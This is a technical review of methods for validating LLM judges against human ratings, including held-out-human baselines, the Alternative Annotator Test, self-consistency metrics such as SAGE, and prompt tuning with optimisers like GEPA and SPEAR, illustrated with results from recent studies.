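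The baseline must also cover the same items as the judge's score. *Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) used GPT-4o to judge whether chatbots gave in to philosophical arguments. GPT-4o's kappa with human labels was 0.51 on 152 items, while two people's kappa with each other was 0.40 on the 30 items they both labelled. On those 30 items, GPT-4o's kappa with people was between 0.41 and 0.47, so most of its apparent lead came from the choice of items. With only 30 items, the human figure is also uncertain by about 0.3 in either direction.

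### Why judges look better on disputed items

He and colleagues also divided the items into groups with high, partial and low consensus. For commit messages, high consensus means all six raters gave the same score, partial means their scores differed by at most one point, and low means they differed by at least two. About half the commit messages fell into the low group, compared with 3% to 12% of the code summaries.

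On low-consensus summaries, GPT-4-turbo seemed far better than people at rating how well a summary covered the content. Its alpha with the pooled label was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while the held-out-human baseline was close to zero for both. These results don't necessarily mean that GPT-4-turbo can settle questions on which people disagree.

Much of this lead comes from how the items were selected. Suppose three people rate a summary 1, 3 and 5. Compared with the median of the other two ratings, the 1 and the 5 are each off by three points, and the 3 matches exactly. The summary is in the disputed group because these three people disagree, and that same disagreement makes their errors large. The judge's score played no part in the selection. A fourth person would have the same advantage, and a rating of 2 from them would miss the panel's median by only one point.

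To test this explanation, He and colleagues held out one human rater to act as the judge and used disagreement between the other two to select the disputed summaries. That rater's alpha exceeded the human baseline by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo's alpha, measured on the same summaries against the same two raters, exceeded it by less, 0.26 for Java and 0.30 for Python.

On disputed "why" ratings of commit messages, GPT-4's alpha was 0.24 higher than the agreement between people, but only 0.06 higher than the held-out-human baseline. Its lead over that baseline fell to 0.03 when three of the six raters selected the disputed messages and the other three supplied the baseline.

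For teams that need a single score, He and colleagues propose human-ceiling agreement, which gives disputed items less weight:

human-ceiling agreement = Σw(R − J) / Σw(R − H)

For each item, H is the average distance between two people's ratings, J is the average distance between the judge's rating and people's, and R is the average distance between a random rating and people's. The weight w is R − H, or 0 if that is negative. A random scorer gets a score of about 0, and the human reference is 1.

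For example, suppose people use all the scores from 1 to 5 equally often overall. An item rated 5, 5 and 5 has a weight of 2, one rated 4, 4 and 3 has a weight of 0.67, and one rated 1, 3 and 5 has a weight of 0. A judge that gives the first two items a 4 scores 0.60, whatever it gives the third. The measure works poorly when people agree barely more often than they would by chance. On readability, the judges' confidence intervals overlapped widely and some judges scored above 1, so the results were not enough to rank all the judges.

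### When more than one answer is defensible

A single rater may also consider a comment toxic under one interpretation and harmless under another. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that making raters choose one answer in such cases can lead to selecting the wrong LLM judge.

Suppose people consider a comment borderline and, when they have to choose, usually call it "not toxic". Judge A also rates it borderline but chooses "toxic". Judge B rates it as clearly not toxic. Forced choices make B look better, although A's assessment is closer to people's. A is the better choice for a moderator who wants to hide anything that could reasonably count as toxic.

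Guerdan and colleagues tested eight models on 11 rating tasks. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by forced-choice agreement with people and Mistral Small ranked seventh. But Mistral Small best reproduced the decisions that would follow from all the answers people found reasonable, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's.

The researchers had people's forced choices but not their full sets of acceptable answers. They therefore assumed that some share of the people who chose one answer would also have accepted the other, and varied that share. The reversal can happen under plausible assumptions, but it may not reflect what these raters would have said. The models, by contrast, answered in both formats. When they rejected a summary's fluency under forced choice, the estimated chance that they would also have accepted a favourable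 answer ranged from 10% to 53% across models.

The simplest remedy is to add an option such as "maybe" or "tie" and explain exactly when to use it. If that isn't possible, raters can tick every answer they find reasonable. This takes more effort, but it may only be needed for a small sample. In the researchers' simulations, 100 items labelled in both formats were enough to choose judges almost as well as with a full set of multiple-answer ratings.

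### The Alternative Annotator Test

A team may also want to know whether a judge agrees with people closely enough to replace one of them. Calderon and colleagues designed the Alternative Annotator Test for this decision:

1. Have at least three people label 50 to 100 randomly chosen items, and run the judge on the same items.
2. Set one person aside. On each item, measure how well the judge matches the remaining people, and how well the absent person matches them. For categories, use the share of the remaining people who gave the same label. For scores, use the root-mean-square difference, where smaller is better.
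3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the absent person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
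5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each person, and correct the p-values for the number of tests.
6. Pass the judge if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose the judge matches the other experts better than one expert does on 20 of 100 items, worse on 25 and equally well on 55. Counting ties for both, the shares are 0.75 for the judge and 0.80 for the expert. With an ε of 0.2, the p-value is 0.014, and the judge passes if its results against two other experts are similar. With an ε of 0.1, the p-value is 0.23 and the judge doesn't win against this expert. A pass means the judge is good enough given its cost, though it may still be slightly worse than the person it replaces.

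To compare judges, Calderon and colleagues average the judge's share from step 3 across all the people. This average can reward a judge for using the most common label. In one set of summaries, people gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. Mistral-v3 gave the top score about as often and averaged 0.87, while other models averaged about 0.45. Yet across all four qualities in that dataset, Mistral-v3's scores correlated with people's at only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues suggest reweighting the items when one label dominates.

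The test is also easier to pass against careless raters, so researchers are asked to report how well the raters agreed and to use a smaller ε if agreement was low.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, adapt the test for cases where different people label different items. They resample the items many times, draw three human labels for each item, and replace one with the judge's. The judge passes if disagreement, measured as 1 minus Krippendorff's alpha, rises by less than 10% in at least 95% of the resamples. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt.

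One dataset of labelled images had known answers, so Omar and colleagues could use it to check the test itself. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is encouraging, but the people were 94% accurate on these images, and the test is less informative when people barely agree. In simulations, even a judge that answered at random sometimes passed when human agreement was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

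### Building the reference set

These studies suggest several rules for the digest team's reference set:

- **Choose raters who suit the question.** In Narayanan's study, the same judge agreed moderately with experts and hardly at all with crowdworkers. People who have read the papers should check accuracy, while the digest's readers should judge usefulness. If specialists and newcomers want different summaries, the team should measure agreement with each group separately.
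- **Get at least three ratings per item on a random part of the set.** Without them, the team can't calculate a held-out-human baseline or find the disputed items.
- **Keep the rating blind and the order random.** Raters shouldn't see the judge's verdicts, each other's ratings or the name of the model that wrote the summary. Each rater should get the items in a different order, and pairs should appear both ways round equally often.
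- **Allow ties.** The instructions should explain when to use them, and the judge should have the same options as the people.
- **Keep every individual rating, with an anonymous code for the rater.** The team can calculate a median later, but it can't recover the individual ratings from a median.
- **Report disputed items separately.** He and colleagues recommend that people continue to review such items. The team should also keep them in the overall result, since dropping them would make the task look easier than it is.

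Rating every pair three times isn't always the best use of a budget. If people are right 79% of the time and make independent mistakes, as in the earlier example, three votes per pair would cut the number of pairs needed to compare two judge versions by about 44%, but raise the total number of labels by about 70%. The team could instead collect three ratings on a random subset, for the baseline, and one rating on each remaining pair. The subset should be random because choosing pairs that look difficult would lower the baseline.

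The team should also plan for the time careful comparison takes. Feng and colleagues' raters averaged 7.3 minutes per pair on the easy questions and 10.4 on the hard ones. At that speed, one person would need 95 to 135 hours to compare all 780 pairs of summaries. Short summaries should go faster, but having people rank small batches or compare a random sample of pairs is still more practical.

### Criteria that change during grading

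Raters also revise their standards as they work, which Shreya Shankar and colleagues called criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). People need criteria to grade outputs, but the grading itself helps them work out what those criteria are. Someone on the digest team might not think about missing sample sizes until the tenth summary that omits one, and then mark down the eleventh for a fault they did not penalize in the first nine.

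The team therefore can't expect to write a final rubric before anyone has read the summaries. It should finalize the labels before tuning the judge, but only after a trial round. Raters can grade a few dozen summaries that won't be in the reference set, discuss their disagreements and revise the rubric. They then label the whole reference set with the final rubric. Having them relabel a few early items at the end shows whether their standards kept changing.

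If the rubric changes, the team should relabel every item the change could affect and rescore all the judge versions. Otherwise, a new version might look better only because it was scored against labels that follow a different rubric.

Changing labels after seeing the judge's verdicts is riskier. Even experts' reference solutions can be wrong, so the judge may have found a real mistake, but the team may also accept a bad correction because the judge's explanation is persuasive. It is safer to give a new rater the disputed summaries without saying which label came from the judge. The rater should also get a random sample of summaries on which the judge and the people agreed, because both may have made the same mistake.

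## Experiments that measure both self-consistency and agreement with people

In theory, a judge must be self-consistent to agree closely with people, but self-consistency doesn't guarantee agreement. Several studies have measured both on the same task, showing how they relate in practice. Most compare different models, so they are a weaker guide for a team choosing between prompts.

### Steady judges that disagree with people

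The two small judges that Tiwari tested were almost perfectly self-consistent but ranked answers poorly. The 300 answers, each scored out of 100, came from a small, 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a 2019 model.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score on all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Pearson's r with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| 95% interval for r | 0.145 to 0.405 | 0.178 to 0.491 |
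| Signed bias | +23.0 | +9.5 |

Random error can't explain correlations this low. The judges hardly varied between runs, and the average human score had an estimated reliability of 0.996, so the highest correlation that noise would allow was close to 1. The two judges also correlated more closely with each other (0.531) than with people. Response length explains little of the gap, since controlling for it changed each correlation by less than 0.03.

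It is less clear that the steadier judge was worse at ranking. The difference between the two correlations is small compared with their intervals, which are probably too narrow because Tiwari resampled answers individually even though each question had three. LLaMA's scores were further from people's mainly because it gave higher scores, and a constant bias doesn't change a ranking.

The judges also had different weaknesses. On mathematics, LLaMA's correlation with people was 0.03 and Qwen's was 0.51, while on instruction following LLaMA's was 0.46 and Qwen's was 0.15. Neither weakness was visible in the overall repeat rates, although each correlation is based on only 60 answers.

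The experiment has limits beyond the judges' age and size. GPT-2's answers are far weaker than those a team would evaluate today, and the raters' scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. People rarely agree so closely about open-ended answers, so an ordinary panel might have given a less clear result.

Newer judges can also be self-consistent without agreeing closely with people. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 compare research ideas in both orders. On novelty, feasibility and expected effectiveness, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same verdict in both orders in at least 89.0% of comparisons, and Opus 4.8 in at least 80.3%. Their rates of agreement with human annotators were almost the same, at 63.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 65.0% for Opus 4.8. Each rate had a margin of error of roughly seven to ten points, so a small advantage for the more consistent judge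 could easily have gone undetected.

The two judges agreed with each other 82.0% of the time, while two people agreed 44.0% of the time. In many of the mismatches between people and judges, one had chosen a tie, and they rarely preferred opposite ideas. Exact agreement therefore overstates how much the judges differed from people.

*Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a study of AI-generated stories in five African communities, reports a much larger gap. People and a judge marked passages, and the researchers measured the overlap with F1, which runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical markings). The judge's average F1 between its own runs was 0.78. Its average F1 against the human markings was 0.08 for Hausa and 0.07 for amaXhosa when passages had to match exactly, and 0.20 and 0.17 when partial matches counted. People agreed with each other much less than the judge agreed with itself, so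 some of this gap probably comes from noise in the human markings.

### Single cases and averages in the court study

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* calls its judges consistent because three different models agreed with each other, but that agreement doesn't show whether each model would repeat its own scores. GPT-5.4 wrote legal analyses of freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and the three judge models then rated how comprehensively it handled each step of the reasoning. On single cases, the judges' rank correlations with the students' average were 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.33 for GPT-5.5.

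The researchers conclude that the judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for people. Their data are too noisy to firmly support the claim about validity. If we take the students' alpha of 0.09 as the reliability of one student's ratings, the average of three students has a reliability of about 0.23. Even a perfect judge would then correlate with that average at only about 0.48, and GPT-5.5 reached more than two-thirds of that maximum.

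The study shows that agreement among judges is a poor predictor of their agreement with people. The judges barely agreed with each other on conciseness (alpha of 0.08) and agreed more on comprehensiveness (0.41), but their correlations with the students were similar for both qualities (0.23 to 0.28 on conciseness).

The judges and students agreed about which prompt produced the best analyses. GPT-5.4 had written them under three prompts: a plain one, one with an expert's four-step strategy, and one with a strategy the model had extracted from the court's official guide.

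| Average comprehensiveness | Students | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's strategy | 4.45 | 4.13 |
| Strategy from the guide | 4.22 | 4.00 |
| Plain prompt | 3.95 | 3.61 |

Average ratings can match even when individual ratings don't, but three prompts can be ordered in only six ways, so this match could also be luck. The students and judges scored the same four steps that the expert's prompt had told GPT-5.4 to follow, which probably raised that prompt's scores from both groups.

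### Judges that are not steady

Some judges do not consistently agree even with themselves. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open models three times each with the same prompt and settings. The tasks included deciding whether a summary was consistent with its source (SummaC) and comparing MT-Bench conversations.

| | Llama 3.1-70B | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
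| SummaC: alpha between runs | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| SummaC: balanced accuracy, one run | 59.1% | 69.8% | 79.4% |
| MT-Bench: alpha between runs | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MT-Bench: agreement with people | 55.6% | 66.8% | 71.9% |

Even Qwen3, the most stable model, gave the same MT-Bench verdict on all three runs only 61.3% of the time. A team that ran it once would treat many nearly random verdicts as firm. Stability also varied with the quality being judged. On another set of summaries, DeepSeek and Qwen3 were fairly stable when rating coherence and factual consistency but very unstable on fluency, where they also agreed poorly with experts.

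In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges repeated their own verdicts 86% of the time, while different judges agreed 76% of the time. The paper compares the 86% with published rates of 66% and 81% for agreement between people. Those rates come from different people judging other items, so they don't show whether one person would repeat a verdict more or less often than a judge.

In Haldar and Hockenmaier's table, the more consistent model is also more accurate on both tasks. Advocates of consistency testing would expect this pattern, and two studies found it across many more models.

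### The case for testing consistency alone

Feng and colleagues argue that a team can assess judges without human labels. Their test, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. It uses two metrics, which they also applied to the graduate students. Instability is the share of answer pairs on which swapping the order produces conflicting verdicts. Order violations are the smallest number of a question's 30 verdicts that must change for the rest to fit one ranking.

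Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, whichever answer it sees first. Its instability on these three answers is 0, because reversing the presentation order never changes its choice. But no ranking fits all three preferences. The judge has two order violations, because both its verdicts on one pair, one for each presentation order, would have to change for a ranking to fit.

The argument for these metrics is that they can detect errors without labels. If the correct verdicts fit a ranking, then contradictory verdicts can't all be correct, and the number of order violations is the minimum number of errors. On SAGE's hard set, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.08 violations per question, so at least 14% of its verdicts must have been wrong.

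Cost is another advantage. A full run takes 19,500 verdicts, which Feng and colleagues price at under $7 with a cheap model. They estimate that people would need about 100 days and $82,000 to make the same number of comparisons. The difference overstates what a team would save, because the team could compare judges using a few hundred human labels. At the same price per comparison, 400 labels would cost about $1,700.

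The empirical evidence comes from a comparison of 13 models. The table gives the Spearman correlations between each consistency metric and the models' error rates on two labelled benchmarks.

| | LLMBar, adversarial part | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Instability | 0.802 | 0.890 |
| Order violations | 0.791 | 0.879 |

Each item in LLMBar's adversarial part pairs a correct answer with one written to look better than it is. The correlations are strong enough that how often each model contradicted itself would have been a good guide to which models judged best. With 13 models, though, the 95% interval around 0.80 runs from roughly 0.45 to 0.94.

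The two metrics aren't independent confirmations, because unstable pairs account for most of the order violations, as they do with the students. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard set, they account for at least 3.75 of the 4.08.

Ramaswamy, Demeure and Rrapaj (2025), in *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores*, found an even stronger correlation using another kind of consistency. A chatbot's Elo score is a rating based on how often people prefer its answers to those of other chatbots. The researchers asked 24 models to judge 2,800 pairs of answers from other chatbots, with at least 20 questions for each pair of chatbots. If p is the share of contests that a judge awards to one of two chatbots, with ties counted as half a win, then:

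consistency = 1 − 4 × average of p(1 − p)

A judge that always favours the same chatbot in each pairing scores 1, and one that splits its verdicts evenly scores 0. This score correlated at 0.91 with the judges' own Elo scores. Ten pairings of very unequal chatbots were enough to reach 0.88, so the test can be small. Its predictions missed the judges' real Elo scores, which ranged from 1008 to 1315, by an average of 35 points.

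### Bad judges with perfect scores

A useful way to check any metric is to test whether a plainly bad judge can do well on it. The table shows the results of applying simple rules that ignore what the answers say to six answers of different lengths.

| Rule | Instability | Order violations |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the longer answer | 0 | 0 |
| Choose the shorter answer | 0 | 0 |
| Call every pair a tie | 0 | 0 |
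| Choose the answer shown first | 1 | 15 |
| Choose at random, without ties | 0.5 on average | At least 7.5 on average |

The first two rules give opposite verdicts on every pair, yet both get perfect scores on SAGE's metrics, because the metrics test only whether a judge follows a clear ranking. SAGE is good at catching position bias and random choice, and several models in its tables scored worse than random choice would. But order violations give only a lower limit on errors, and a judge with no violations can still get all 30 verdicts wrong.

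Real judges don't follow rules this crude, but a digest team's judge might consistently prefer summaries that sound confident. Applying that preference more consistently would improve its SAGE score.

Another problem with Ramaswamy and colleagues' consistency measure is that an ideal judge would not score 1 on it. Suppose one chatbot gives the better answer to 70% of questions. A judge that was always right would choose that chatbot 70% of the time and score only 0.16. If a judge instead recognised the chatbot's style and always chose it, it would score 1 despite being wrong on 30% of the questions.

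The measure predicts how much people like the judge model's own answers, which isn't the same as how well the model judges. Models that write well may also tend to judge well, but Ramaswamy and colleagues didn't compare the judges' verdicts with people's votes on the same pairs.

Different consistency tests can also favour different judges. In another SAGE test, each model scores answers one at a time, and Feng and colleagues check whether those scores match its pairwise choices. On the easy set, GPT-5-Chat ranked first of 13 models on this test but seventh on instability, while GPT-4o-mini ranked second and eleventh. A team that wants to choose a judge by consistency alone must first decide which kind of consistency to use, and would need other evidence to justify that decision.

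### Comparing models and comparing prompts

The strong correlations in both studies come from comparing different models. More capable models tend to be better at many things. They may contradict themselves less, detect more errors and write answers that people prefer, even if greater consistency doesn't itself improve their judgment. The digest team, however, usually chooses between several prompts for one model, where general ability stays the same.

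A made-up example shows how far the two comparisons can diverge. Suppose three models each judge with a short prompt and a long one.

| | Repeatability, short prompt | Agreement with people, short prompt | Repeatability, long prompt | Agreement with people, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 0.50 | 60% | 0.60 | 58% |
| Middling model | 0.65 | 68% | 0.75 | 66% |
| Strong model | 0.80 | 76% | 0.90 | 74% |

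Across all six versions, repeatability and agreement with people correlate at 0.86. Within each model, however, the more repeatable prompt produces lower agreement. Choosing a model by repeatability would therefore work well here, but then choosing its prompt the same way would reduce agreement by two points.

The example shows only that a high correlation across models can occur whether the relationship across prompts is useful, useless or harmful. There is no evidence that real prompts follow the example's pattern.

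The correlation can also weaken among models of similar ability. Ramaswamy and colleagues divided their judges into low-, middle- and high-performing groups and found correlations within the groups of 0.74, 0.76 and 0.12, respectively. The groups were small, so these figures are imprecise, but the correlation was weakest among the high-performing judges, which are the ones teams mostly choose between.

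SAGE also overlaps with one of the benchmarks used to validate it. RewardBench 2 supplied labels for 599 of SAGE's 650 questions, and Feng and colleagues calculated the models' error rates on that subset. The 0.89 correlation therefore doesn't show how well consistency on one set of questions predicts accuracy on another. The LLMBar result, which is somewhat lower, is better evidence of that.

Each of LLMBar's adversarial pairs has a correct choice, so the result is about how well a judge resists misleading answers. It may not hold when the judge must predict which of two accurate summaries readers would find more useful.

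Feng and colleagues also report that SAGE's metrics correlate at 0.60 to 0.64 with the width of the confidence intervals in an automated chatbot ranking. This suggests that a judge that is stable on SAGE also gives more precise rankings elsewhere. But a biased judge can produce narrow intervals around the wrong ranking.

### Changing one judge at a time

A few experiments keep the model fixed and change how it judges. The results depend on what changes.

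Haldar and Hockenmaier tried two ways of dealing with inconsistent verdicts on SummaC. Switching off random sampling makes a model repeat its verdict exactly, but accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.7 points across the three models. These drops were no larger than the usual variation between runs, so they are weak evidence of harm but better evidence that removing the variation doesn't make a judge more accurate. Taking the majority verdict from three runs with random sampling on raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

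*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that consistency and accuracy can improve together within one model. The baseline judged each pair of answers in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdicts differed. TrustJudge instead adds the probabilities the model gives each verdict in the two orders and chooses the verdict with the highest total. The table shows how often sets of five answers contained contradictory preferences, and how often the verdicts matched human-checked labels.

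| Judge | Contradictory sets, before and after | Match with labels, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.7% → 17.8% | 72.1% → 78.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% → 8.5% | 75.7% → 81.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 15.2% → 4.4% | 80.4% → 81.6% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% → 6.0% | 78.7% → 81.5% |

Part of this improvement comes from how the researchers count ties. When one answer is labeled better, a tie counts as an error, so breaking the tie can raise agreement but can't lower it. A judge that tied on 14% of such pairs would gain seven percentage points of agreement on them, on average, by breaking the ties at random. Wang and colleagues also found that most contradictions came from ties, so breaking ties would improve both measures even if the judge were no better at judging answers.

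Some of the gain is probably real, since combining the verdicts from both orders uses more information than discarding them when they conflict. Combining them, like taking a majority vote, leaves the prompt unchanged. Rewording the prompt is riskier because it can also change which qualities the judge rewards.

In one of two prompt changes that Feng and colleagues tried, the judge wrote a rubric once for each question and applied it to every pair. This reduced instability by 16.1%. They conclude that judges otherwise change their criteria from pair to pair. That is plausible, but they measured only consistency for this change, and a fixed rubric could also make a judge apply a poor criterion more consistently.

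The other change was to ask for a verdict without an explanation. On the hard set, this cut DeepSeek-V3's instability from 0.467 to 0.349 but raised Qwen3-30B's from 0.413 to 0.649. These figures don't measure accuracy, so they aren't enough for a team using DeepSeek-V3 to decide whether to drop the explanations. Han and Kim's rewritten rubrics, described earlier, show that stability and accuracy don't always improve together.

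### An experiment that would decide it

To find out whether consistency is a good way to choose prompts, researchers would need to test many prompts on one model and measure both consistency and agreement with people. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses a similar design, keeping GPT-4o as the judge while varying parts of the evaluation set-up and measuring both consistency and correlation with human scores. But it examines the effects of particular choices, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning. Estimating how well consistency predicts agreement with people would take a larger and more varied set of prompts.

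A suitable experiment could work as follows:

1. Fix the model and its settings, and write about 40 prompts that a team might realistically use. Include some written to increase consistency and some written to fix known faults.
2. Run every prompt twice, in both orders, on pairs that people have judged without seeing the model's verdicts.
3. For each prompt, calculate its repeatability, instability and agreement with people.
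4. Calculate the correlation between consistency and agreement across the prompts.
5. Repeat with several other models, and analyse each model separately.

The number of prompts matters because each prompt supplies only one point for the correlation. If the observed correlation were 0.5, the 95% interval would run from about 0.22 to 0.70 with 40 prompts, but from −0.19 to 0.86 with ten. Rewordings that barely differ would add less information, which would make these intervals too narrow.

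The number of labelled pairs also matters, because with few pairs the agreement figures are noisy and can hide a relationship between self-consistency and agreement with people. Suppose the prompts' true agreement with people has a standard deviation of three points, and that for any two prompts, exactly one is right on 15% of pairs. With 100 labelled pairs, even a perfect relationship would produce a correlation of only about 0.74. With 400, it would be about 0.91.

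Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested several judge designs on ten reasoning models. The choice of design rarely affected accuracy in judging whether answers were correct, but detailed prompts reduced leniency by 28.9 percentage points. An experiment on pass/fail judges should therefore record leniency as well, since two prompts could be equally self-consistent and accurate but pass very different numbers of answers.

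For the digest team, the most useful result would be how much agreement with people they lose by choosing the most consistent prompt. The researchers could use half of the labelled pairs to find the prompt that agrees best with people, then compare it with the most consistent prompt on the other half. If the two usually did equally well, teams could choose prompts without labels and use people only for a final check. If the most consistent prompt usually did several points worse, the labelling saved would not be worth the lost agreement.

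The experiment would need few human labels, because the same 400 pairs could test every prompt. Running 40 prompts twice on each pair in both orders would take 64,000 verdicts per model, about three times as many as one run of SAGE.

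## Experiments in tuning a judge to human labels

A team that has human labels can tune its judge directly to agree with those labels, instead of using consistency as a guide. In experiments, tuning often improves agreement on new items, but usually by less than the improvement measured during tuning.

### What a team can tune

A team tuning a judge can change the prompt (its wording, rubric and any worked examples), the model, the scale, the format of the verdict, or the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. In *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025) varied most of these together. They created 4,480 judges by combining 80 prompts, seven open models, four temperatures, and the option of showing the answers in one order or both, then compared the judges' choices with human votes on pairs of chatbot answers.

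The model mattered most, and the format of the verdict mattered almost as much. The best format was a score from 0 to 10 for each answer. Averaging over both answer orders raised agreement with people, while higher temperatures lowered it. A worked example helped large models but hurt small ones. Asking for an explanation before the verdict lowered agreement, though Salinas and colleagues warn that this may not hold for reasoning models. They drew these conclusions from the settings that appeared most often among the top 100 judges, each scored on 400 pairs. An agreement rate on 400 pairs has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the broad patterns are more trustworthy than the order of any two judges.

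Among the finalists, judges that changed their verdict less often when the answers were swapped also agreed more with people, with a correlation of −0.79 between flip rate and agreement. But the finalists differed in model as well as prompt, so this result has the same limitation as the earlier comparisons between models.

A team that runs an open model itself can also use soft prompt tuning, which adjusts a prompt made of numbers and leaves the model unchanged. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) placed 32 trainable vectors in front of a written rubric and adjusted only those vectors. They used thousands of labelled items, far more than most teams have.

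### How an automatic prompt optimiser works

An automatic prompt optimiser proposes a revision, scores it on labelled items, keeps the better prompt and repeats. A well-known example is GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, designed for language-model systems in general. Applied to a judge, it works as follows:

1. Split the labelled items into a feedback set and a selection set.
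2. Score the starting prompt on every selection item and put it in a pool.
3. For each selection item, find the prompts in the pool that score best on it. Drop any prompt that another one dominates, then draw one of the rest at random, favouring those that lead on more items.
4. Run that prompt on a few feedback items. Collect the judge's reasoning, its scores and any written feedback, such as the human raters' explanations.
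5. Have a language model work out from this material what went wrong and revise the prompt.
6. Run the revision on the same few items, and discard it if the score hasn't improved.
7. Otherwise, score the revision on the whole selection set and add it to the pool.
8. Return to step 3 until the budget runs out, then choose the prompt with the highest average on the selection set.

Step 3 keeps the search from getting stuck on one early success. In tests with a small model on four tasks, always revising the top-scoring prompt raised the average score by 6.1 points, while GEPA's method raised it by 12.4. The tasks included question answering and instruction following, but not judging.

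*SPEAR* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fixed loop with an agent that decides when to score the prompt, rewrite it or stop, and can write code to analyse the judge's errors. On one judge with five possible labels, the agent counted which labels the judge confused most often, rewrote the definitions of the worst pair, and then moved on to the next pair. If a rewrite lowers the selection score, the system restores the best earlier prompt. Kappa rose from 0.20 to 0.98 in the best of five runs and to 0.86 in the worst. These scores come from only about 50 items, which the system had also used to choose its prompts.

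### Results on unseen items

The soft-prompt study provides the clearest evidence that tuning can work. Janusko and colleagues tuned four small open models to rate bias, toxicity and personalisation, training on 9,615 chatbot turns and testing on 1,941 others. Agreement with people rose for all four models on all three qualities.

Some of these gains were large because the starting judges were very poor. Llama 3.1 8B partly reversed the toxicity scale, and flipping its scores raised its alpha from −0.54 to 0.39. Giving Qwen 3.5 9B the longer guidelines written for the human raters raised its alpha on toxicity from −0.40 to 0.76 without training. The tuned judges still did better than judges given these guidelines, but a clearer rubric is worth trying before tuning.

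The toxicity judges also improved on ToxiGen, a separate set of 940 texts, where the best reached an alpha of 0.62. For the main comparison, the researchers used the test items to choose the better of two training set-ups. This should inflate the results only slightly, because there were two options and nearly 2,000 items. Most gains held up across three training runs.

The search by Salinas and colleagues found judges that were cheaper but not more accurate. On 3,000 new pairs of answers, the best judge they selected matched people's votes 49% of the time and cost $0.48 per 1,000 verdicts. An existing judge design using GPT-4o mini matched 50% of the time and cost $1.20 per 1,000. Always choosing the longer answer matched 42% of the time.

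Tuning can also produce a prompt that does much worse on new items. In the earlier example from *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, the researchers ran DeepSeek V4 Pro while revising the prompt. The table shows the quadratically weighted kappa between each of five judges and the human labels under the final prompt.

| Judge | 540 tuning items | 108 held-out items |
|---|---|---|
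| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.555 | 0.350 |

The other judges held steady, so the held-out items weren't harder in general. The researchers suspect overfitting, which is plausible because only DeepSeek's mistakes had guided the revisions. With only 108 test items, some of the drop may be chance, but it is four times as large as the next biggest change. The table doesn't show whether tuning helped any of the judges, since that would require running the original prompt on the held-out items too.

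Relying on DeepSeek as the judge would have changed the study's conclusion. The study tested whether models describe data less faithfully when the data contradict the models' prior knowledge. The measured penalty was 0.177 points on a five-point scale with DeepSeek as the judge and 0.049 with Kimi. DeepSeek's scores had been within one point of the human label on 81% of the tuning items, which might have seemed good enough.

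Lu and colleagues report even larger gaps on two of three tasks in which a judge checks details that an AI assistant extracted from recruiters' requests. They split 130 labelled items in half and calculated kappa on each half.

| Task | SPEAR, development half | SPEAR, test half | GEPA, development half | GEPA, test half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment type | 0.820 | 0.377 | 0.480 | 0.691 |
| Job location | 0.845 | 0.594 | 0.456 | 0.173 |
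| Unsound inference | 0.895 | 0.979 | 0.808 | 0.947 |

On employment type, SPEAR does better on the development half and GEPA does better on the test half. Lu and colleagues mainly blame the small number of items. They describe re-scoring finished prompts, so the optimisers may already have used both halves for selection, in which case the gaps would reflect noise more than overfitting. Either way, 65 items were too few to choose an optimiser for that task. Their cleaner evidence comes from sorting banking questions into 77 types, which isn't a judging task. On about 231 unseen questions, SPEAR raised kappa from 0.79 to 0.93, while GEPA reached 0.82.

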